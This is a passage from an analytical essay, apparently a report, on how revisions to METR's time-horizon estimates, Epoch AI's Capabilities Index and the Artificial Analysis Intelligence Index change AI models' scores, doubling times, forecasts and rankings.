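Here *α* is an AI model's ability, *β* is the slope that all models share, and *f* converts a task's human time *t* into its difficulty for AI. The function *f* is a monotone spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces that never turns downwards. If *f* were a straight line, the formula would reduce to METR's curve with a shared slope. Barry had also tried splines, without much success, but he fitted a separate one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a single spline for all the models, so each model's results help determine the spline's shape.

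The other statistical model also gives each task its own difficulty and lets tasks in the same family share whatever makes them unusually easy or hard. It also accounts for how repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. If attempts were independent, the shared-slope fit would predict that an AI model gets the same result on every attempt for about 60% of tasks, but the actual share is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks.

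In their fit, the difficulty of this suite's tasks for AI models rises almost steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

On a flat stretch of the curve, a small improvement in success rate can raise the horizon a lot. Suppose a model passes 55% of two-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, and its success rate crosses 50% at about eight minutes. If it improves by five percentage points at every length, the crossing moves to 30 minutes, so the horizon almost quadruples. On a steeper stretch, with a slope of 0.8, an improvement from 45% to 50% on tasks of a given length raises the horizon by only 29%.

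Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks they had not used for fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four of them, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. They then scored the predictions with four rules, two of which focus on predictions near 50% and 80%, and weighted the tasks in three ways. On all 12 measures, both new models did better on average than the shared-slope fit.

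Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. The gain for most individual AI models was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes from all 26 together. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the new curve adds little to the argument over Opus 4.6 except support for a shared slope.

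The reason for the flat stretch is unclear. Errors in the human times might contribute, since these models take the times as given, but errors of similar size everywhere would flatten the whole curve, not just one part of it. The suite may contain unusually hard two-minute tasks or unusually easy half-hour ones, in which case a different suite could have a flat stretch elsewhere or none at all. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the same could happen with tasks longer than those METR has now. The increase in difficulty from a 10-hour task to a 100-hour task may not match the increase from a one-hour task to a 10-hour task.

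Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their estimates of each AI model's ability, *α*, without converting ability into minutes. After they stretched and shifted the ability scale to fit, the two series matched almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's horizons matched these abilities better than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. METR's chart may therefore show the models' relative abilities very well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

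### Corrections that stay inside the interval

METR responds that reasonable modeling choices generally leave its estimates inside the published confidence intervals, and that task selection adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. For Opus 4.6, a 35% reduction gives 7.8 hours, within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR insisted, in a post that Lee quotes, that METR's warnings about very noisy results should be taken at face value.

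METR is probably right that the tasks matter more. But the top of Opus 4.6's interval is more than 12 times the bottom, so an estimate can change a lot and still fall inside it. Even so, if the noise adjustment is combined with using only private tasks, both defensible choices, two of the four methods in the table give horizons below 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval. Those figures are very uncertain, and METR does not claim that they are better than its own.

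METR's 95% intervals are narrower for the GPT-4 generation, so a revised estimate is more likely to fall outside them. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for those models do. They use METR's tasks, human times and recorded attempts, so the whole difference comes from the analysis.

Most of the alternative analysis choices lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raise the 80% horizons. But Opus 4.6's interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, so someone who looks only at the interval would think a much higher figure more plausible than the alternatives suggest. The interval also could not have revealed the March mistake, because METR applied the same penalty in every bootstrap draw.

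A 17% correction is still small compared with the pace of change. Wikipedia gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 4.3 months. At that rate, the correction to Opus 4.6 equals a little over a month of progress, and a 35% reduction would equal less than three months. A mistake of this size matters little when asking whether horizons will be much longer in two years, but more when comparing two models released a few weeks apart or checking whether a new model is above the trend.

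Cotra avoids some of the problem by looking at the tasks themselves. In January 2026 she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and after Opus 4.6 she thought this was much too low. She points out that METR's data had 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She relies on these counts instead of taking the 12-hour estimate literally. The counts involve no fitted curve, so they were the same before and after 3 March. They still depend on the estimated human times, however, and solving a task occasionally is a lower bar than solving it half the time.

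## Indexes that recompute every model at each update

Adding a new model to METR's chart does not change the horizons of older models. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates all the scores in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) together and recalculates them when new results arrive. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that benchmarks AI models, is a weighted average of test results, and the company changes the tests and weights every few months. Old scores change routinely in both indexes. ECI scores usually change by a fraction of a point, while GPT-6 Astra lost eight points on the Artificial Analysis index within weeks of its release.

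### How Epoch AI estimates capability

The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Many models have results on only some of them, so a plain average would favour models that happened to take the easy ones. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

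$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 ECI points to move its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

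METR's curve has the same shape, but METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long people take to do it. Epoch has no outside measure of difficulty and estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. New evidence about a benchmark's difficulty can therefore change the estimates of models' capability, and vice versa.

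The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, and the published interval covers the middle 90% of them. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end gives little information about how far the model is from the benchmark's difficulty.

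### The two anchors

The formula doesn't fix the scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and converts every other model's raw capability *c* to match:

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20\,\frac{c - c_{\text{Sonnet}}}{c_{\text{GPT-5}} - c_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

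The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses a different scale, so its numbers don't match ECI values.

The anchors keep the scale from drifting, but they also mean that a change in an anchor model's estimated capability doesn't appear in its own score. If new results raise GPT-5's raw capability so that its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet grows by 5%, GPT-5 still has an ECI of 150. The other models' scores move towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixed score of 130, and those further from 130 change more. A model at 140 drops to about 139.5, one at 162 drops to about 160.5, and one at 100 rises to about 101.4.

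### How a new benchmark changes an old score

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that scores may shift slightly "even for models whose data have not changed". A made-up case with three models and two benchmarks illustrates how this can happen. For simplicity, both benchmarks have the same slope and count equally.

| | Lower anchor (130) | Upper anchor (150) | Model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 27% | 73% | – |
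| Benchmark 2 | – | 50% | 73% |
| Benchmark 3, added later | 12% | 88% | – |

The formula turns each score into a distance from the benchmark's difficulty. Scores of 73% and 88% are one and two units above it, and scores of 27% and 12% are one and two units below. The anchors are two units apart on Benchmark 1, and that gap equals 20 ECI points, so one unit is 10 points. Model X is one unit above the upper anchor on Benchmark 2, which gives it an ECI of 160.

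Benchmark 3 then puts the anchors four units apart. The joint fit averages the two gaps to three units, so each unit now equals only 6.7 points. Model X was never tested on Benchmark 3 and is still one unit ahead of the upper anchor, but its ECI falls to 156.7.

Adding a new model can have a similar effect, because its results change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks it was tested on. Corrected results for an existing benchmark, such as those from version 2 of FrontierMath, can also do this.

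The real index changes much less than the one in this example because it covers well over a hundred models, whose many overlapping results keep the estimates stable. The real fit could also attribute the wide gap on Benchmark 3 to a steeper slope.

### Published vintages of the ECI

Epoch AI has attached tables of ECI scores to several of its analyses. The newest models in the table for its comparison of American and Chinese models date from December 2025. Another table accompanies a note, featured in Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2026, about GPT-4's long lead. A third accompanies an analysis of the growth of the best scores and uses the index as it stood on 1 September 2026.

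| Model | Models to December 2025 | About July 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.8 | 129.3 | 129.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 141.8 | 141.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 142.9 | 143.0 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 | 146.5 | 146.4 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 150.7 | 151.7 |
| Muse Spark | – | 154.6 | 152.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 161.0 | 162.5 |
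| GPT-5.5 Pro | – | 161.3 | 161.7 |

Across 59 models with scores in both 2026 tables, the average change was about a third of a point, and only four scores changed by more than one point. From the first table to the last, the average change across 44 models was about 0.6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed the most, by 2.5 points.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a third of a point equals about nine days of progress, and Muse Spark's two-point fall equals about seven weeks. Muse Spark was a recent release, so its first score may have been based on few results.

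Epoch estimates that five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a third of a point would be a change of about 5% in the horizon. METR's 55% increase in GPT-5's time horizon in January 2026 would be a little over three points, more than any model moved between these tables.

Epoch AI also includes different data in different analyses. It extended the data for one analysis back to December 2021, while the September table starts in 2023. The December table gives GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro a single shared score of 152.0, while the later tables list them separately, both with higher scores. Rounding can also make a change look bigger. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 0.4 points, but its rounded score rose from 161 to 162.

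The intervals changed far more than the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval ran from 158.4 to 170.3 in the July table and from 159.0 to 164.9 in September, about half as wide. The July table also gives an interval for GPT-5, even though it is an anchor, while the other two tables do not. Epoch probably changed how it applied the anchors when it calculated uncertainty. The September analysis refers to 500 bootstrap samples, but the current method page describes a Bayesian fit, so Epoch may have changed the whole estimation method since then.

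### What Artificial Analysis changed

Artificial Analysis chooses its weights instead of estimating them. In version 5.0.1, the current one, four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) each count for a quarter of the score. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* goes back to January 2024 and includes a version that lasted one day. These are the main changes to the tests since the start of 2026:

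| Version | Start | Added or upgraded | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench |
| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders for three tests, updated τ³-Banking | – |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
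| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, original CritPt |
| 5.0.1 | November | Better grading for CritPt v2 | – |

By November, none of the ten tests in version 4.0 remained in the index in its original form. Some had become too easy for newer models. VentureBeat's report on the January overhaul described tests becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improve. Artificial Analysis also wanted to change the index's emphasis, and presented version 4.1 as a shift towards agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

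Replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers models' index scores even if the models themselves haven't changed. If a model scores 95% on a test with a weight of 10%, and 35% on the test that replaces it, its index score falls by six points.

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Four tests added since version 4.1.1 (AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0) make up 40% of version 4.3. If the rest of the index had stayed the same, the eight-point fall would mean Astra scored about 20 percentage points lower on these tests than on the ones they replaced. This is only a rough estimate because the weights of other tests also changed.

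Smaller updates have smaller effects. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that version 4.1.1, which replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests, raised scores slightly and left rankings largely the same. An evaluator that uses AI models as graders may also have to revise its methods when those models are withdrawn. While version 4.0 was in use, Artificial Analysis had to replace the graders for AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA because the old grading models had been deprecated.

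### Older models and older scores

According to its version history, Artificial Analysis regraded SciCode in version 4.2, after lengthening a time limit that had caused slow but correct code to fail, and regraded all models on CritPt v2 in version 5.0.1. The history doesn't list which older models it ran on the newly added tests. It ran at least some of them, since GPT-5.5, its reference model for AA-Briefcase ratings, came out in April, months before that test joined the index.

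AA-Briefcase could have made this index behave more like the ECI. It simulates long office projects, and its results take the form of an Elo rating, which depends on how a model's work compares with that of other models. New competitors would normally keep changing the old ratings. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, then converts it:

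$$\text{AA-Briefcase score} = \frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}$$

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. At a 15% weight, a difference of 100 Elo points changes the index score by 0.75 points. Freezing ratings keeps old scores unchanged within a version, but models added at different times may have been compared with different models. In September the company also replaced the AI judges that compare the models' work, so ratings frozen before and after that change may not be fully comparable.

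The version history records what changed but not the scores that models had before. The chart on Artificial Analysis's home page has a version number, and some old scores survive in dated announcements or on other websites. For example, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) preserves the scores from 7 June, when version 4.0 was still in use and Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4. Without the version numbers, GPT-6 Astra's score of 53 from September would look like a large step backwards from Claude Opus 4.8, which was released in May.

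### What each design gains

Epoch can add a hard benchmark without rerunning old models, and it can keep an easy one that still separates the weaker models. GPT-4 from March 2023 therefore still has a score (126.2 in the September table) on the same scale as models tested on much harder benchmarks. But comparing them depends on results from many other models and assumes that one underlying ability explains results on every benchmark. The interval around GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide, compared with just over two for GPT-5.1. Some of the benchmark scores come from developers' own reports, which can be selective, although Epoch adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the bias.

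An Artificial Analysis score is easier to break down. Anyone can multiply the test results by the published weights, see why one model scores higher than another, and disagree with the weights. The company can also drop a test as soon as it stops being useful, or give more weight to the work that customers now want from AI. The drawback is that each major version starts a new series, which can't include withdrawn models.

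The ECI has been steadier, partly because its anchors fix the scale and partly because the large amount of shared data keeps most other models' scores from moving far. Epoch says it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive. If it switched anchors, every ECI score could change at once, and scores from before the switch would need labels just as much as Artificial Analysis scores do.

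## How far growth trends moved

People who use METR's chart to forecast usually care more about the growth rate than about any single time horizon. The January 2026 revision left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mostly because it lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4.

### How revised scores change a doubling time

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons. With logarithms to base 2, an increase of one means one doubling:

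$$\log_2 h = a + s\,d, \qquad T = \frac{1}{s}$$

Here *h* is a model's horizon, *d* is its release date in days, *a* sets the line's level and *s* is its slope in doublings per day. The doubling time is *T* = 1/*s*. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line up or down but doesn't change its slope, so *T* stays the same. Lowering the horizons of early models and raising those of later ones makes the line steeper and *T* shorter.

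For a line through just two models, the formula becomes

$$T = \frac{d_2-d_1}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after GPT-4 0314. On the old suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 0314 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 5.74 doublings, or one every 172 days. On the new suite, it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.51 doublings, or one every 151 days.

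GPT-4's lower score accounts for about four fifths of this difference. Its score fell 35%, which widened the range by 0.63 doublings at the bottom, while Opus 4.5's score rose 11%, which widened it by 0.15 at the top.

### METR's old and new trends

METR fitted trend lines over three periods. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them. The last column converts each doubling time into the factor by which horizons grow in a year.

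| Models released since | Old suite (TH1) | New suite (TH1.1) | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 (stitched series) | 3.6×, 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 4.6×, 6.9× |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 10×, 17× |

METR's revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 21%. The growth rate is the inverse of the doubling time, so it rose by 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. METR describes the change as 20% more rapid progress, but that figure corresponds to the drop in doubling time.

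METR also cautions that the old and new trend lines since 2023 use overlapping but not identical sets of models. This difference probably didn't contribute to the change, because fitting a line to just the seven models with published scores on both suites also gives a 26% increase in the growth rate. Their doubling time is 174 days with the old scores and 138 days with the new ones.

The same fit shows which models were responsible. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the steepness is

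$$s = \frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)\,\log_2 h_i}{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average release date. A revised score therefore tilts the line more if the model came out long before or long after the average date, which for these seven models is late November 2024.

| Model | Days from the average release date | Change in score, in doublings | Share of the change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
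| GPT-4 0314 | −625 | −0.63 | 33% |
| GPT-4 1106 | −388 | −1.24 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +88 | +0.10 | 1% |
| o3 | +139 | +0.36 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | +175 | +0.23 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | +252 | +0.63 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +361 | +0.15 | 4% |

About three quarters of the change comes from the revised estimates for the two GPT-4 models. If METR had revised only the estimates for the five models from 2025, the doubling time in this fit would have fallen from 174 days to 163 instead of 138. GPT-5's 55% rise is the most striking change in the January comparison, but it affected the trend much less than GPT-4's drop of a few minutes.

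This makes the faster growth rate less certain than it looks, because a few unusually hard short tasks could have lowered both GPT-4 scores. Both scores also fell between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that a small change in success rate can change a horizon a lot.

The trend since 2024 leaves out these two models, but it also includes a weak early model, GPT-4o from May 2024, whose score fell from 9.2 minutes on the old suite and infrastructure to about 5 on the new ones. A line from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 113 days with the old scores and 93 with the new ones, close to METR's fitted values of 109 and 89. METR gives no confidence interval for either value, and a line over such a short period depends heavily on each model in it.

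METR's March 2026 correction of its curve fit slowed the estimated growth because it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Lowering only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time in the two-model calculation from 151 days to 159.

### Why the trend since 2019 barely moved

METR's stitched series combines the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new scores for later models, so these three models have the same scores in the old and stitched series. They have a lot of influence on the growth trend because they came out long before the others.

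Adding the older models to the seven above also changes the effect of the GPT-4 revision. The average release date moves back to about August 2023, between the two versions of GPT-4. Lowering the March version's score now makes the line slightly steeper, while lowering the November version's score makes it slightly flatter, so the two effects roughly cancel. The 2025 models' higher scores still steepen the line, but the effect is small over almost seven years, and METR's different selection of models was enough to offset it.

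So the agreement between 195.8 and 196.5 days is weak evidence that changing the suite made no difference to growth. METR notes that the stitched series looks slightly less linear and has a slightly lower *R*², which measures how closely the points follow the line. One would expect this from lower scores in the middle of the period and higher scores at the end. The new data suggest slower growth up to GPT-4 and faster growth after it, and a single straight line averages the two.

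### Whether chance could explain the change

The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. The old estimate of 165 days is slightly above the new interval's upper limit of 161 days.

METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from the overlap, because the intervals assume an entirely new set of tasks and TH1.1 kept many of the old ones. Two polls of mostly the same people should give similar results, so a difference that would be ordinary between polls of separate groups would be surprising.

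On a logarithmic scale, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 13% for the old doubling time of 165 days and 10% for the new one of 131 days. If the two suites had no tasks in common, the difference between the doubling times would be 1.4 times its standard error, which is unremarkable. If the shared tasks give the two estimates a correlation of one half, the difference would be about twice its standard error, which would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. The true correlation is unknown, and it may be lower than one half because few of the longer tasks carried over unchanged. This rough calculation gives moderate support to METR's view that the new tasks reflect a slightly different trend.

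### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times can also make a growth rate wrong. In a reanalysis from late November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3, and their confidence intervals widened by 14%.

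These results are consistent because an error shared by all the human times changes every horizon by the same factor, which does not change the growth rate. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months, and that shift would not grow over time.

Stronger engineers may have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the doubling time itself. If METR gave its long tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average engineer would have needed. This would understate the horizons of recent models, while GPT-4's would be about right.

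In that case true growth would be faster than METR reports. Suppose an average engineer would need 50% longer than the listed times on tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, and exactly the listed times on tasks near GPT-4's. Opus 4.5's horizon would then be 480 minutes instead of 320, and the doubling time between the two models would be 139 days instead of 151. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed to check this.

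Despite this gap, the reanalysis helps compare sources of error. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 changed the trend since 2023 more than twice as much as any tested treatment of the human times changed the doubling time. Growth rates seem to depend more on which tasks are in the suite than on how precisely METR timed them.

### New models or a new method

The January comparison is unusually informative because METR scored the same models twice. More often, an organization publishes one doubling time and then a shorter one a few months later, and readers have to work out whether AI progress sped up or the measurement changed.

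In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 8 months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, which implies a 70% higher growth rate.

New models could have shortened the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, but only if they were much better than earlier ones. Suppose the first trend covered two years, which is three doublings at 8 months each. Three months later, a 4.7-month doubling time over the full 27 months requires 5.7 doublings. The best new model would have to complete tasks almost seven times as long as the previous best model could, while the old trend predicted tasks about 30% longer. If the first trend covered only one year, the tasks would still have to be more than three times as long.

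Changing a trend's start date can have as large an effect as the 41% fall in the institute's figure, even without any new model. On METR's old suite, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109, a 44% reduction.

To separate the effect of the new models from that of the revised method, evaluators can refit the November trend with the later models added but the same tasks, scoring rules and start date. The resulting change is the effect of the new models, and any remaining difference from the February figure comes from the method. These effects can't be separated using the two headline figures alone, so the fall from 8 months to 4.7 months doesn't by itself measure how much progress sped up in those three months.

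METR's newest doubling time, reported with the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, across TH1.1 and the newer TH2. That is shorter than the 131 days METR had found for the period since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for the period since 2024. If the new figure is quoted without a start date, readers could take it as either a speed-up or a slowdown.

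Joining two suites also recreates the problem with the stitched series, this time for the most recent models. If TH2 gave the latest models horizons 50% longer than TH1.1 would have, a measured doubling time of 110 days over two years would be about 121 days without that difference.

Even when the suite stays the same, a new model's score can be too uncertain to show whether growth has changed. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval around the 12-hour estimate was very wide. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

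### Unreleased models at Anthropic

A growth estimate also depends on which models the evaluator is allowed to see. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including scores for unreleased models. It found that the company's scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

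Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the figures differ because it included new models that were not yet public. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that there were three of these, all stronger than any model then public.

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore came from additional data. The earlier figure lies well inside the interval around the new one and was not necessarily a mistake. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the added internal models rule out an interpretation that public models alone could support, in which there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

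A ratio like 1.9 also depends on its baseline. METR says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. It also says an index of easily checked tasks may overstate real improvement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that part of Anthropic's faster growth came from catching up with the leading companies. A single company's acceleration can therefore be larger than that of the best models overall.

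METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Outsiders can't recalculate the estimate the way they can refit METR's public time horizons.

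### What a shorter doubling time does to a forecast

Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how these choices affect predictions. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The 2019 to 2025 trend, a little less than two doublings a year, implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

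The table extends each of METR's trends from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 320 minutes to the end of 2026:

| Trend since | Projection with the old doubling time | Projection with the new doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 29 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 69 hours | 124 hours |

The change of suite raised the projection based on the trend since 2023 by more than half, to above Cotra's 80th percentile. But the choice of start date matters even more, since projections on the new suite alone range from 22 to 124 hours depending on the date chosen. Revising past scores cannot determine which period best predicts the next one.

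Within weeks, Opus 4.6 cast doubt on the lower projections. The trend since 2023 on the new suite predicted about 8 hours for a model released at that time, and METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The interval around that estimate extended down to 5.3 hours, below the prediction, so the result was suggestive but not conclusive.

An error in the level of the horizons affects a long-range forecast less than an error in the growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. It also finds that correcting this changes timelines by no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 14 months at 131 days each or 10 months at 89 days each.

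Naam's criticism is more serious for forecasters because it concerns both the length of the horizons and how fast they grow. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, he estimates the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or unsolvable requests, and nine minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If horizons double every 131 days, a factor of 33 corresponds to a delay of about 22 months.

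He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, the gap would keep widening. But four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder tasks as they learn to trust it, which would hold the measured horizon down. The 80% horizon is also a weak basis for forecasts. METR (2026) calls it "kind of an afterthought" in a January note on the method's limits.

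The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used the faster growth rates in its forecasts. Its April 2026 update put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. METR's trend since 2023 fits that range on the new suite, TH1.1 (4.3 months), but not on the old one (5.4 months). The switch to TH1.1 was therefore enough to produce a similar estimate, but new evidence from Opus 4.6 was also available by April.

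The two-model calculation gives a rough estimate of how much the change of suite and the new model each contributed. From GPT-4 0314 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 172 days with the old scores. Switching to the new scores shortens it to 151 days, and then replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 shortens it to 138. In the reverse order, replacing the model shortens it to 150 days, and then using GPT-4's new score shortens it to 138. Averaged over the two orders, each change accounts for about half of the reduction.

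The change of task suite moves a forecast date more when the target is further away. Tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours) are 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's 12 hours. METR's trend since 2023 reaches them about four months earlier on the new suite than on the old one. For tasks that take a working year, the difference is about eight months. Any larger shift in a forecast at that time had to come from something else, such as newer models, a later start date for the trend, or a different view of how much AI will speed up its own development.

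## How far rankings and comparisons held

A revision can leave a growth trend unchanged and still alter people's conclusions about which of two models is ahead, by how much, or whether one held the record on a certain date. In METR's and Epoch AI's revisions, the sizes of the gaps between models changed most easily. The order mostly held, except between models that were already close. Records were easily overturned because a new record holder often leads by very little.

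### Order and gaps in METR's revisions

In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models, and its comparison table gives both an old and a new horizon for seven of them. Those seven kept their order. The figures below show how many times as long the first model's horizon was as the second's:

| Comparison | Old suite (TH1) | New suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 over GPT-4 0314 | 1.6 | 1.03 |
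| Claude 3.7 Sonnet over GPT-4 1106 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| o3 over Claude Opus 4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 over o3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 looked clearly better than the March version on the old suite, but their horizons on the new suite differ by only 0.1 minutes, which rounding alone could produce.

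Opus 4.5's smaller lead over GPT-5 makes progress in late 2025 look slower. The two models came out 109 days apart. METR's old trend since 2023 predicted 1.6-fold growth in that time, so the original 2.1-fold increase looked unusually fast. The new trend predicts 1.8-fold growth, so the revised 1.5-fold increase looks slightly slow.

The unchanged order is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR mostly re-estimated models that were near the frontier at release. Those models are spread over almost three years, so they are easy to put in order. Among the 2025 models, the revision changed the ratio between two horizons by at most 45% (GPT-5's horizon rose 55% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose 7%). A change of that size can reverse a pair only if the two horizons were already within 45% of each other. Of the ten pairs among the five 2025 models with both scores in METR's comparison, only Claude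 Opus 4 and o3 were that close.

METR's comparison also lists five 2025 models that have only an old score, including Grok 4 (109 minutes), Claude Opus 4.1 (114 minutes) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (122 minutes). Counting these five gives 45 pairs of models, and 18 of those pairs were close enough to reverse. The revision therefore hardly tested the comparisons most likely to reverse.

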